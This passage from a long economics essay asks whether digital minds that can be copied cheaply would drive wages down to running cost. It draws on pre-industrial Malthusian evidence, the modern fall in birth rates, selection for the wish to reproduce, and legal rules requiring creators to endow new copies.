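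A cartel can therefore last only if it includes everyone who can do the work, or if its members can detect and punish extra copying. A family with a rare skill that outsiders can't learn might sustain a cartel for a long time, especially if its members care more about the family's total income than their own. But it would also have to prevent theft. Hanson told io9 that thieves could steal a copy of a mind and force it to compete with its original, and that some emulations would offer themselves as "open source", free for anyone to copy and willing to do any task. One excellent lawyer who became open source could end a cartel of lawyers. A legal limit on copying would bind outsiders too, if a government could enforce it.

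### Who receives the rent?

In the numerical example with 100 million minds, each mind earns a wage of 1 a year, just enough to keep it running, regardless of who owns the resources. Total wages are 100 million a year, and so is the resource rent. If all the minds own equal shares of the resources, each also receives 1 in rent, so its income is 2, twice subsistence. If the first 1 million minds own all the resources, each of these founders receives 100 in rent, and the other 99 million minds have only their wage.

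Copying has raised each founder's income from 20 to 101, although the wage has fallen by nine tenths. People who own resources therefore have a strong reason to favour unlimited copying, even if they also work for a living.

The model in Korinek (2018), *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, fits copies better than most of the later work because it treats humans and machines alike. Both supply labour and use resources to maintain themselves and multiply. Land and energy are fixed. If humans own them, the machines multiply until each earns only its subsistence, and humans receive all the rent. Korinek notes that the machines in this outcome could be either owned by humans or "emancipated but broke", so legal freedom alone would not raise a digital mind's income.

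At the opposite extreme, the machines own everything and produce only for one another. Korinek uses this case to reject the idea that an economy needs humans as customers. As machines improve, human wages and the human population in the model both fall towards zero, except in a few cases, such as when humans keep all the property or when machines have no use for the resources that humans need.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) agree with Caplan that investment income could make humans richer while wages collapse, and they expect this to happen for most people. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in this view. Trammell also expects most people to live on investments or redistribution. Restrepo suggests that governments could treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and share out the returns.

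Private saving would help copies less. A human who works today can save before wages fall, but a copy made afterward never earns a high wage to save from. Unless it has a claim on public income, it starts with only what its creator gives it.

The benefit of sharing rent also depends on how much rent there is. If resource owners received 5% of output instead of half, rent would be only about 0.05 per mind when the wage reached 1, so equal ownership would raise incomes from 1 to about 1.05. Incomes double in the numerical example only because resources are scarce enough for their owners to receive half of all output, and that scarcity also makes wages fall quickly.

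## How strongly did population growth hold down incomes before industrialisation?

So far the case for falling wages has come from models. Human history is the longest record of how a real population responds to income. According to the Malthusian model, a larger population lowers incomes, and higher incomes make the population grow. Economists have good evidence that larger populations lowered incomes. Their evidence that higher incomes made populations grow is weaker, and it suggests that the growth was very slow.

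### Wages after the Black Death

Epidemics help economists study how population affects incomes because they reduce the number of workers but leave land and technology unchanged. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate that the Black Death of 1348 reduced the population of England by 32%. More plagues followed, and between 1300 and 1450 the population fell by half while real wages (what a day's pay could buy) rose substantially. From 1450 to 1600 the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels.

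Landowners tried to stop wages from rising after the plague. In 1351 the Statute of Labourers capped wages at their pre-plague level. The cap may have worked for a few years, but wages rose strongly in the 1360s, so Bouscasse and colleagues compare 1340 with 1360. They find that 1% fewer people meant wages about 0.7% higher, so the loss of 32% of the population would have raised wages by about 31%.

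In the fuller model, which includes capital, 1% more land raised English output by 0.54% before the Industrial Revolution. The numerical example uses 0.5% for fixed resources, so it resembles medieval England quite closely. Steam power later made production less dependent on land, and the English figure had fallen to 0.29% by 1860, so the example resembles a modern economy much less.

England had about as many people in 1630 as in 1300, and they earned about the same. If the English had found better ways of producing things, the same number of people would have earned more, so technology had improved little. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity growth was zero until about 1600. They assume that employers paid workers what their work added to output, which is a strong assumption for a country that had serfs. They use the wages of unskilled builders partly because building work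 was relatively voluntary.

The plague is much weaker evidence that high wages made the population grow. Wages were high for a century after 1348, but the population kept falling for most of that century. Disease and other causes of death unrelated to income reduced the population until about 1500.

### Better technology before 1500

If the model is right, countries with better technology in 1500 should have been more crowded than others but no richer. Ashraf and Galor tested this prediction in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011) by comparing countries.

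A simple comparison of technology and population could mislead, because large populations may also invent more. Ashraf and Galor therefore needed something that affected medieval technology but was not a result of medieval population. They used the number of years since people in each country took up farming, because early farmers had a head start in writing, metalworking and transport. They also measured land quality, based on the share of land that was arable and on its soil and climate.

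Population estimates exist for 147 countries in 1500. Comparing countries on the same continent, and adjusting for latitude and access to water, Ashraf and Galor found that a 1% longer history of farming went with a population density 1.09% higher. Income estimates exist for only 31 of these countries, so they ran both tests again on those 31:

| 1% more of | Population density in 1500 | Income per person in 1500 |
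|---|---|---|
| Years since farming began | 1.34% higher | 0.16% higher |
| Land productivity | 0.58% higher | 0.04% higher |

Neither effect on income is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the results for the years 1 and 1000 are similar. A further check on cause and effect used the number of domesticable wild plants and animals in each region to predict when farming began. In the 96 countries with data, the effect on density rose to 2.08%. There were too few income figures to run this check for income.

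The finding about density is solid, but the finding about income is imprecise because the data cover so few countries. The 95% range around the income estimate of 0.16 runs from about −0.1 to 0.4. At the central estimate, a country that had farmed for twice as long as another was 2.5 times as densely populated and 12% richer. At the top of the income range, it was about a third richer. The data therefore rule out technology having as large an effect on income as on density, but they don't show that it had no effect on income.

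The income figures, which come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, are also doubtful. The economist Lemin Wu suspects that they contain a Malthusian assumption. His *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?* (2015) calls them "guesstimates" and cites later research in which income per person doubled in England between 1270 and 1700 and almost tripled in the Netherlands between 1000 and 1500. Clark objects in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy* that Maddison made the opposite assumption, that better technology must have improved people's lives, and so has western European incomes more than doubling between the year 1 and 1820. Ashraf and Galor tried giving more weight to the countries with more frequent income data, and then to those with larger populations, but reweighting can't remove a bias that runs through all the figures. The effect of early farming on income in 1500 was still not statistically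 significant, although one estimate rose to 0.28.

### How slowly did the English population respond?

Bouscasse and colleagues use wages and population in a single country from 1250 to 1870 instead of Maddison's data. They estimate how much faster the population grew when incomes were higher, and use this to work out how long a wage gain lasted.

Let s be the percentage by which the wage falls when the population grows by 1%, and let γ measure how strongly population growth responds to income. If x is the gap between the population and its equilibrium level (measured in logarithms, so that equal percentage changes count equally), then a decade later the gap is

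x′ = (1 − sγ) x

The gap shrinks by a fraction sγ each decade, and the wage returns to its old level at the same rate. A useful measure of this speed is the half-life, the time it takes for half the gap to close.

The answer depends on whether the number of days people worked each year stayed the same. One reconstruction finds that it fell sharply after the Black Death, so yearly incomes rose less than daily wages. Each percentage point of extra income must therefore have had a larger effect on population growth than daily wages suggest.

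| Assumption | γ, with its 95% range | Half-life before the Industrial Revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Days worked stayed the same | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.12) | 356 years |
| Days worked changed | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | 115 years |

The first range includes zero, so if the number of working days stayed the same, income may have had no effect on population. Even with γ at 0.09, doubling everyone's income would have added only about 0.6 percentage points to yearly population growth. Earlier estimates by other economists, using data from 1540 onwards, put the half-life at 107 and 431 years.

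Bouscasse and colleagues suggest two reasons for population's weak response to income. Births and deaths may not have been very sensitive to modest changes in income, and parents with more money may have spent it on raising their children better instead of having more.

If population growth responds only weakly to income, incomes can stay well above subsistence for as long as technology improves. Each improvement raises the wage, population growth lowers it, and the wage settles where the two balance. With γ at 0.09, productivity growth of just 3% a decade would eventually double the English wage, and 6% would quadruple it. On these figures, the model allows for prosperous periods such as ancient Rome, Song China and the Dutch golden age, which historians have often cited as evidence against Malthus. Once productivity stopped growing, wages would fall back over several centuries.

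Population growth held down incomes only weakly, but it still affected English workers. Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 even though productivity rose, which Bouscasse and colleagues attribute to rapid population growth. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and the version of their model that allows the number of days worked to change accounts for most of that increase.

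### Which families had more children?

Researchers can also look for the response in the records of individual families. Cummins (2020), in *The micro-evidence for the Malthusian system*, used the parish registers of 41 French villages and judged each family's status from the husband's occupation. Infants in poor families were no more likely to die than infants in rich ones. However, richer men married younger women and so had more surviving children. The difference between rich and poor was much smaller than in England.

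Results from England depend on the period. In *Living Standards and Mortality since the Middle Ages* (2010), Kelly and Ó Gráda found that harvests strongly affected medieval death rates, among nobles as well as unfree tenants. By 1650 the link had weakened considerably, even though real wages were falling, but it lasted another century in London. In *The Preventive Check in Medieval and Preindustrial England* (2012), they call the earlier evidence on marriages and births "rather weak". Using records from individual parishes instead of national totals, they found that both did respond to living standards.

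These studies support the direction of the Malthusian response but reveal little about its long-run strength. Rich villagers may have married younger women because they were richer than their neighbours, an advantage that would not spread to everyone if the whole village became richer. Bad harvests may also have only delayed marriages by a year or two. Countries also differed in ways that the theory did not predict. Wrigley and Schofield's standard work, *Population History of England*, had led historians to expect marriages to respond more to economic shocks in England than in France. *Life Under Pressure* (1984) reports the reverse for 1670 to 1870, and questions whether Malthusian models are useful for this period at all.

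### Was the long run too long to matter?

Bret Devereaux, a historian of Rome, accepts Malthus's logic but doubts that it explains much history. In *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, Devereaux (2025) argues that "the Malthusian long run is so long that it almost doesn't matter." He is responding to readers who insist that Roman prosperity can't have mattered, because a better-run society would soon have had more people and been just as poor.

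Devereaux argues that farming populations rarely had time to reach the limit of their resources. Farming reached Britain only about 6,500 years ago, and much of the American Great Plains and the Eurasian steppe was still grazing land 150 years ago. Populations grew slowly, so an invasion, a plague or a new technique usually came first. A society that found a better way to feed itself could therefore stay better off for centuries, which is as long as most states last. Devereaux grants that there were "Malthusian interactions", most clearly in wages before and after the Black Death, but he thinks the great epidemics had more to do with trade, crowded cities and unfamiliar diseases than with hunger.

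The English estimates largely agree with him about timing. If a society's wage doubled and nothing else changed, it would fall back so slowly that few people alive at the time would notice. After a century, the wage would still be 46% above its old level with a half-life of 115 years, and 77% above it with a half-life of 356 years.

Devereaux also points out that world population never stopped growing after farming began, and he takes this as a sign that new resources kept arriving before the old ones ran out. Clark emphasises how slowly population grew. It rose from perhaps 100,000 in 130,000 BC to 770 million in 1800, which works out at 2.005 surviving children per woman, and Clark infers that some force must have held growth within narrow limits.

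Slow growth of this kind is compatible with incomes close to subsistence. Bouscasse and colleagues cite an estimate that world population grew by 0.6% a decade between 1200 and 1500. If population growth everywhere had responded to income as strongly as the higher English estimate implies, incomes only 7% above subsistence would have produced that growth. So continuous growth is weak evidence that people were comfortable. But Clark's figure doesn't show that poverty limited growth, since epidemics unrelated to income could have done the same.

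Devereaux also objects that people can become better off without having more food. He compares two families that each eat 3,000 calories a day. One lives in a plastered house with a tiled roof, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct, and the other lives in a thatched mud hut. A basic Malthusian analysis treats them as equally well off.

Wu turns this idea into a theory. He divides goods into bread, which feeds a growing population, and flowers, which people enjoy but which do little to help them raise children. If bread per person rises, the population grows until bread per person falls back to its old level, but flowers per person can rise without limit. If methods of growing flowers improved by 0.1% a year faster than methods of making bread, flowers per person would double about every 700 years and be more than 20,000 times as high after 10,000 years. Nothing like this happened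 before industrialisation, so Wu argues that Malthus's mechanism can't explain why living standards stagnated.

Wu's own explanation is migration. People tend to leave places with plenty of food but few luxuries for places with more luxuries, and they take their farming methods with them. Methods that feed many people therefore spread further than methods for producing luxuries, even if inventors improve the latter faster. In Wu's simulations, a very small bias in migration can cancel a strong tendency for living standards to rise.

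The simulations show only that migration could have had this effect. If the newer estimates of English and Dutch incomes are right, there was also less stagnation to explain. Wu's account still includes the Malthusian response, since bread per person returns to the same level, so it gives no reason to think that a population could multiply without using up what it needs to survive.

### If the response took months

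Before industrialisation, population growth pushed human incomes back towards subsistence, but so slowly that a gain could last for several lifetimes. In an economy of digital minds, copying would remove that delay.

Applying the equation for England to digital minds gives a rough idea of what would change. Suppose digital minds double their numbers in a month when the wage is twice their running cost. Then γ is 1 per month, or 120 per decade, over 1,000 times the higher English estimate. If the wage falls with population as it does in the numerical example, the half-life is about six weeks. In the table, each population starts at twice its subsistence wage, technology does not improve further, and wages are given as multiples of subsistence.

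| Time passed | England, half-life 356 years | England, half-life 115 years | Digital minds, half-life 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| 1 year | 2.00 | 1.99 | 1.00 |
| 100 years | 1.77 | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| 500 years | 1.30 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

Technology would also do much less to keep wages up. Productivity growth of 3% a decade would keep English wages at about twice subsistence, but the wages of these digital minds only 0.05% above running cost. Devereaux thinks new techniques and other lucky interruptions rescued farming societies every few centuries. For these digital minds, they would have to come every few weeks to have the same effect.

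The reasons that Bouscasse and colleagues give for the weak English response would mostly disappear for digital minds too. A copy needs no upbringing, so its creator has no reason to spend more on raising one copy well instead of making two. Wu's flowers would also do little to keep incomes up. In his model, people keep their luxuries because everyone wants them and those who would rather have more children are at a disadvantage in finding a partner, but a digital mind needs no partner to be copied. As with Hanson's lawyers, a few minds willing to live without luxuries could be copied to supply a whole trade, which would bring its wage down to running cost.

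The doubling time of a month is only an assumption, and a shortage of chips or power stations could make it much longer. But even a half-life of ten years would be less than a tenth of any of the English estimates.

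## Does the modern fall in birth rates count against the forecast?

The forecast assumes that minds multiply when they can afford to, and humans have largely stopped doing that. People in industrial countries became many times richer than medieval labourers and had fewer children, and most of the world has since followed. A critic can ask why emulations, which would be copies of humans, would respond to wealth by multiplying.

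In Clark's model, the birth rate rises with income. If it instead falls below the death rate at high incomes, a rich population shrinks, and the people who remain have more land each and become richer. In the numerical example, if the population shrank by 1% a year, wages would rise by about 0.5% a year, and nothing would pull incomes back to subsistence.

### How far have birth rates fallen?

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) conclude that humanity is probably now below replacement fertility, the level at which each generation is just large enough to replace the last. They say this has never happened before, even in wars or pandemics. Replacement takes about 2.1 children per woman where few children die, and slightly more for the world as a whole. Their paper, *Terra Incognita*, covers 236 countries and territories from 1950 onwards and separates a shared worldwide trend from each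 one's own trend, which points downwards in 219 of them and is levelling off in none.

The Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026), in *新研究* ("New Study"), reports estimates of about 2.2 children per woman or fewer in 2026 and a peak population of 9 billion in 2056. The latest official projection is higher. The United Nations (2024), in *UN projects world population to peak within this century*, expects growth from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100.

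Wealth no longer reliably predicts who has few children. The rich countries fell below replacement only after they became wealthy, but birth rates are now falling at lower incomes and often faster, as Economics Observatory notes in *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*. Fernández-Villaverde writes in *The Luxury of Children* (2026) that many rich people and countries now have higher fertility than many poor ones. The claim that wealth itself lowers birth rates is therefore too simple. A better objection to the forecast is that people all over the world choose to have fewer children than they could raise.

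### Would the same causes apply to a copy?

Economists disagree about why this happened. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) lists the common explanations: more women in paid work, higher incomes, lower child mortality, better contraception, and a preference for having fewer children. Most of these have no counterpart in the copying of digital minds, and one has the opposite effect there.

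One explanation for the fall in birth rates is the cost of parents' time. Suppose raising a child takes 5,000 hours that a parent could have spent at work. The parent gives up $50,000 at a wage of $10 an hour and $200,000 at $40 an hour. A higher wage gives parents more money but also makes each child more expensive. An emulation loses almost no working time when someone copies it. The main cost is hardware, whose price need not rise with the wage, and the copy can earn that wage from its first day. So a wage rise that would discourage people from having children would make copying more profitable.

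Where skilled work pays well, parents also spend more on educating each child and so can afford fewer children. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect that modern society, with its large organisations and formal credentials, discourages people from having a third child and makes it easier to have none. They offer this conjecture because they think none of the usual explanations fits a decline concentrated among poorer and less educated women. A copy of a digital mind starts as an adult with its original's training, so neither argument gives its creator a reason to limit the number of copies.

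Lower child mortality explains part of the fall in births but not the fall below replacement. To expect two adult children, a couple needs four births if half of all children die young but only two if nearly all survive, and the next generation is the same size in both cases. Copies skip childhood, so nobody would make extra ones in case some died young.

Digital minds would have the equivalent of perfect contraception from the start, because nobody copies a mind by accident while trying to get something else. Someone has to want each copy to exist, though this could be a lender or an employer as easily as the original. Human parents pay for their children and usually see little of their later earnings, whereas the lawyer in Hanson's example can borrow the price of a copy and let the copy repay the loan.

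Two recent explanations for low birth rates concern what adults want from life. In *The Downside of Fertility* (2025), Claudia Goldin blames a mismatch between women, who have gained more autonomy, and men, who benefit more from traditional roles. As a result, some women with careers have no children, and others wait too long. This mismatch can't affect copying, which needs no partner. In *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, Kearney and Levine (2025) argue that parenthood has become less central to adult life as norms changed and people found more to do with their time and money, which they call "shifting priorities".

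The shift in priorities away from having children could carry over to emulations, because an emulation of a person who doesn't want a family would start out with the same priorities. Hanson concedes that it is hard to predict whether emulations would want copies more or less than people now want children. If nearly all of them disliked the idea, the average birth rate might be low at first, so the defence of the forecast depends on the few that didn't.

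### Selection for the wish to reproduce

If people differ in how many children they want, and children tend to take after their parents, each generation contains more people from families that wanted many. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, studied this process using a growth model in which population depends on people's choices. In the model's equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that leave the most descendants given the available resources, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain.

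A version of Clark's model with two groups shows why. Suppose both groups live off the same land. Births equal deaths at an income of 10 in the first group, whose members want comforts before children, and at an income of 4 in the second. As long as income is above 4, the second group grows, which lowers everyone's income. Once income drops below 10, the first group shrinks. The economy settles at an income of 4, and the first group dies out even though its members' preferences never change.

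Selection need not favour having as many children as possible as soon as possible. In Hansson and Stuart's model, people end up acting as if they gave every future generation's welfare the same weight as their own, so they save and invest. Jason Collins, summarising the paper in *Natural selection and saving*, notes that a harsh environment can select for hard work and thrift. The result is a sparse population with a lot of capital per person.

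Hanson used this work in 1994 to argue that low birth rates would not last. The centuries of rising wealth span only about a dozen generations, and he called Europe's declining populations "a temporary aberration" caused by rapid changes in the way people live. He worried that small minorities who wanted very large families, such as the Hutterite religious group in the United States, might eventually dominate. Bostrom agrees in *The Future of Humanity* that low birth rates would not last if society stopped changing. People would then slowly evolve an aversion to contraceptives and a strong desire for big families, which would eventually prove Malthus right.

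How long that takes depends on the doubling time. Suppose 1% of a population doubles at regular intervals while the other 99% stays the same size.

| Doublings | Size of minority | Size of the rest | Minority's share | Time if it doubles every 20 years | Time if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 60 years | 3 months |
| 5 | 32 | 99 | 24% | 100 years | 5 months |
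| 6 | 64 | 99 | 39% | 120 years | 6 months |
| 7 | 128 | 99 | 56% | 140 years | 7 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99 | 91% | 200 years | 10 months |

The Amish, a traditional Protestant group in North America, and the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews, have doubled in number roughly every 20 years. The blog post *Amish and Haredi Family Sizes* (2025) finds in official American data that both groups still have very high fertility. It identifies them by the languages they speak, so part of any apparent rise in fertility may come from less religious families giving up those languages.

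A human minority has to keep its way of life for 140 years to become the majority, and much could change in that time. Hanson thought the world was changing too fast for human evolution to catch up. He expected the economy to grow faster than humans can have babies, so human incomes would keep rising unless artificial wombs arrived or resources and new knowledge ran short. His Malthusian forecast is about emulations, and it doesn't require the human birth rate to recover.

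### Will inherited fertility reverse the human decline?

Researchers still disagree about the human case. Collins and Page argue that population forecasts should allow for genetic inheritance. Twin and family studies in modern societies attribute 20% to 40% of the variation in family size to genes. The figure was close to zero before the modern fall in birth rates, perhaps because few people could control how many children they had, so differences in how much they wanted children mattered less.

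Their forecast uses a standard equation from animal breeding. Let f be the average number of children per woman, θ the average size of the family that children come from, and h² the heritability, meaning the share of variation due to genes. Over one generation, fertility changes by

Δf = h² (θ − f)

The two averages differ because large families contain more children. If five women have no children and five have four each, f is 2, but every child comes from a family of four, so θ is 4. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, for which θ is always f + 1. With their heritability of 0.3, fertility in countries that have completed the transition to small families therefore rises by 0.3 children per woman each generation, or 0.05 every five years.

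This small change adds up over a century. By 2100, European fertility in their forecast is 2.46, compared with 1.83 under the method the United Nations used at the time. World fertility is 2.21 instead of 1.82, and world population, at 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion, is still growing.

So far, birth rates have fallen, contrary to the forecast. Collins and Richards (2012), in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, proposed that a recent rise in rich countries' birth rates was the start of a lasting recovery driven by selection. But American fertility was already falling, and went from 2.1 in 2007 to 1.57 in 2025, according to *Are big families the solution to declining fertility*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. World fertility has already fallen to about the level that Collins and Page expected at the end of the century. These failures don't refute the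 theory of selection, because a change in culture can easily outweigh a gain of 0.05 children every five years. Collins and Page acknowledge that new ways of life could delay a recovery. But their equation has no point at which fertility stops rising, which makes it a poor guide to the distant future.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Research Note*, criticise the equation for leaving out how many children people want. They also show that inheritance alone can't guarantee growth. Let F be the number of daughters that a woman in a high-fertility group has, and p the share of those daughters who keep the group's preference for large families. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks when

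p × F < 1

In their example, women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters each and women in the other group have 0.33. Of the first group's daughters, 80% stay in that group, and 25% of the second group's daughters join it. Although daughters tend to resemble their mothers and one group is well above replacement, the whole population eventually shrinks by about 1.3% a generation.

High-fertility groups are also having fewer children than they used to. Arenberg and colleagues looked at 48 mostly developing countries, which account for 60% of the world's births, and found fertility falling in all but two. In India, it fell in all 16 groups they defined by region, religion, education, and urban or rural residence. Among both religious and non-religious American women, those born in the 1970s had on average about 20% fewer children over their lifetimes than those born in the 1940s.

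The fall in birth rates is good evidence against a recovery soon, but it doesn't rule out an eventual takeover by an exceptional minority. Bostrom cites a 1985 study in which the average Hutterite woman had nine children. That is about 4.5 daughters, so if nearly all survived, the group could grow even though many left, as long as more than about 22% of daughters kept its ways. Arenberg and colleagues allow that such groups might meet the condition for growth, and their argument doesn't establish how long a group could keep meeting it.

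Newer work has not settled the question. Galiani and Sosa (2025), in *Composition Beats Collapse*, model how parents pass on their culture and find that religious groups with many children and few defectors make up a growing share of the population until the total starts to grow. This result depends on how they divide the population, because a growing minority appears in such a model only if it is modeled as a separate group. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find that wherever the number of children women have over their lifetimes has become low, it has not recovered, and they think persistently low fertility is likely. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect at most a small rebound without a large change in society, though they say AI or a change in the population's make-up could alter this.

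### Why copies inherit preferences more faithfully

Arenberg and colleagues' condition also shows why the human dispute has little bearing on emulations. Selection is weak in humans because p is well below 1 and F is small, but copying raises both.

A child gets half its genes from each parent, grows up among other people, and may reject its parents' beliefs. The geneticist Ronald Fisher estimated in 1930 that a woman could expect only 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had. A copy, by contrast, starts with its original's whole mind, including the memories, habits and convictions that made the original willing to be copied. It has no second parent to dilute these traits and no childhood in which to pick up different ones.

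The copy may still change its mind later. Suppose every willing mind makes one copy a month, so F is 2, counting the original. The willing group would shrink only if more than half of its members lost their willingness every month. If 10% did, the group would still grow by 80% a month. A lender could also save the state of a mind that had proved willing and start each new copy from that saved state, so changes of mind wouldn't build up over the generations. One good argument against copying might persuade a whole family of copies at once, because its members think alike, but another willing family could then take over the work.

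Hanson expects lenders to speed up selection by looking for the few capable people with the most extreme and adaptable values, who are the most likely to repay. The willing minority could then be most of the emulated population from the start, instead of taking seven months to outnumber the rest. He also expects selection to change attitudes to death. Some copies will run out of money and lose their hardware, and minds that regard this as little worse than forgetting a drunken evening will take risks that others refuse.

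The modern fall in birth rates is weak evidence against the forecast. It shows that a population can become richer and choose to have fewer children, but even the most willing human parents can have only perhaps ten children, and they can't make those children want large families too. Emulations would repeat the human pattern only if almost every capable mind refused to copy itself, or if a law restrained the willing ones. Hanson would not welcome such a law, since he regards this kind of selection as desirable.

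### Why reckless copying fails

In the long run, Hanson expects selection to favour the lineages that earn the best return on their wealth, counting what they spend on copies, skills and leisure. Minds that copy themselves as often as they can, because they like the idea of having many copies, would become more numerous for a while and then lose out. Minds that are too reluctant to copy would also lose out.

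Suppose running a mind costs 1 a year and overcrowding has pushed the wage down to 0.9. Two families each have savings of 1,000, which earn 5% a year. The reckless family runs 1,000 copies, each losing 0.1 a year. The careful family keeps its copies in storage and leaves its savings invested. After about 14 years, the reckless family has spent everything and its copies stop running, while the careful family has 2,000. With fewer minds competing for work, the wage rises again, and the careful family can run copies that cover their own costs.

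Hanson concludes that emulations would give up "frills" that don't help them produce more over the long term, but would not become as poor as possible. They would still take time off that keeps them productive, because the output gained would make up for the time lost.

The same selection makes Bostrom's forecast about average income less likely, because it disfavors resource owners who spend their rent on copies that earn less than they cost to run, as long as those owners bear the losses.

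## What happens if creators need only cover a new mind's running cost?

A subsistence-only rule makes creators bear some of the losses when a copy can't pay for itself. Its effect on wages depends on what counts as covering the copy's running cost. Lawmakers could write the rule in three ways:

- An expected-wage test requires the creator to show that the new mind will probably earn at least its running cost.
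- A deposit rule requires the creator to set aside the running cost for a fixed period, such as a year.
- A permanent-fund rule requires a capital sum whose interest will pay the running cost for as long as the mind exists.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a bond "adequate to meet the needs of offspring" but don't say how long it must last, so it could be any of these.

### When does copying stop being profitable?

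Consider a creator who wants only to make money. Let w be the yearly wage, c the running cost, r the interest rate and K the endowment, which the new mind keeps. The wage must first cover the running cost, which leaves w − c. The creator receives a share s of this through a loan, a contract or outright ownership of the mind. This is called recapture.

The creator therefore gains s(w − c) a year and gives up rK, the interest that the endowment would have earned in the creator's own account. Making another mind is profitable as long as

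s(w − c) > rK

Every new mind lowers the wage a little, so under free entry copying continues until the two sides are equal. The wage at that point is

w = c + rK/s

In the example so far, c is 1 and the wage starts at 10 with 1 million minds. Suppose the interest rate is 5% and creators recapture everything above running cost, so s = 1.

| Version of the rule | Endowment K | Wage when copying stops | Number of minds | How long a mind can run without work |
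|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-wage test | 0 | 1.00 | 100 million | Not at all |
| One-year deposit | 1 | 1.05 | About 91 million | 1 year |
| Permanent fund | 20 | 2.00 | 25 million | Indefinitely |

The expected-wage test changes nothing, because profit-seeking creators would stop at a wage of 1 anyway. A one-year deposit raises the wage by 5%, and both rules produce the Malthusian result. The permanent fund keeps the wage from falling below 2, which is still only a fifth of the starting wage.

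The last column shows the main benefit of a deposit. An expected wage is an average, so some minds will earn less. If half earn 1.5 and half earn 0.5, the average mind passes the test, but half of all minds can't pay for their hardware. A deposit of 1 keeps one of these low earners running for about two years while it looks for better work. The forecast can also go out of date quickly. A mind created when the wage is 5 passes the test easily but earns only 1 a few doublings later.

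Even with s = 1, the new mind gets something from its endowment. When copying stops, the creator takes as much from the wage as the endowment pays in interest, so the mind's total income equals the market wage. Under the permanent-fund rule, a mind earns 2, hands over 1 and receives 1 in interest, which leaves it with 2. It spends half of that on staying in existence.

The interest rate matters for a deposit but not for a permanent fund. Hanson expects interest rates to rise if minds run faster and build up wealth at a matching speed. At 50% interest, a one-year deposit would stop the wage at 1.5, with 44 million minds. The fund would then need only 2 instead of 20, but its yearly interest would still equal the running cost, so the wage would still stop at twice the running cost. (If hardware became cheaper, that would be twice a smaller number.)

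The formula assumes that a mind keeps earning forever. Shulman and Bostrom expect "obsolete" minds to be erased often and replaced with more productive ones because of economic pressure. If a mind could work for only ten years, and nobody got its endowment of 20 back afterwards, the creator would need about 2.6 a year to recover the 20 with interest. Copying would then stop at a wage of about 3.6. If the endowment instead returned to the creator when the mind stopped running, copying would stop at a wage of 2 again, but the creator would have a reason to shut down an old mind and use its fund for a new one. A law on endowments therefore also has to specify who receives the fund when a mind stops running.

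Economists have studied a similar problem with human children. *Property rights and efficiency in OLG models with endogenous fertility* (Schoonbroodt and Tertilt, 2013) represents the ownership of children by a single number, the smallest transfer that parents may make to a child. If the number is positive, children have a legal claim on their parents' income, much like an endowment. If it is negative, parents can take some of the child's wages, as with recapture.

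In their simplest example, parents value children only as an investment, so parents with no claim on a child's wages have no children. If parents can claim an amount ω, and a child costs θ to produce, they have children until the return ω/θ equals the return on ordinary savings. The condition for copies is the same, with K as the cost and s(w − c) as the claim.

### How can a creator get the endowment back?

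Suppose the law requires a permanent fund of 20, and the creator provides it as a loan at 5%. The new mind receives 1 a year in interest and owes 1 a year in interest. The creator has given up nothing, because the loan pays as much as any other investment, so anything the creator recaptures from the wage is pure profit. The condition for profitable copying becomes

s(w − c) + rK > rK

The two rK terms cancel, and copying continues until the wage falls to 1. The new mind nominally holds 20, but K is effectively zero.

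Hanson notes that a copy could borrow from the original or anyone else, and that the arrangement might share risk, as a joint investment does. If a copy's running cost is 1 a year and its wage falls from 5 to 1, the wage still just covers its hardware bill. But if the copy also owes a fixed 2 a year, it can't pay both, so the debt can push it below subsistence. If it instead owes a share of whatever it earns above running cost, it owes nothing at that wage.

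To have any effect, the rule would have to count what a mind owns minus everything it owes, including under promises it made before it was copied. Banning loans from creators wouldn't be enough, because a creator could hand over the 20 and then charge the new mind 20 for its training on its first day. Or an unrelated bank could lend the money to the mind, which then pays the creator a fee.

Even a debt-free fund can fail if the creator may claim the whole wage, not just the part above running cost. The creator could argue that the fund already pays for the hardware, so the mind doesn't need its wage. With a fund of 20, creating minds then stays profitable until the wage falls to rK, which is 1. The mind lives on its interest of 1, works full time for its creator and has nothing to spare. A permanent fund therefore keeps the wage from falling below 2 only if the law also lets the mind keep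 an amount of its wage equal to the running cost.

### Creators who don't need a profit

Some people would want copies for their own sake, out of vanity, affection or religious duty. If having a copy is worth v a year to its creator, copying stops at

w = c + (rK − v)/s

as long as v is smaller than rK. With a permanent fund and s = 1, a creator who values a copy at 0.5 a year stops at a wage of 1.5 instead of 2. A creator who values a copy at 1 or more would pay for the fund as a gift, whatever the wage was. Wages could then fall below 1, and the only income the rule guarantees is rK, the bare running cost. A mind whose wage had fallen to 0.5 would have an income of 1.5, and a mind that found no work would have 1.

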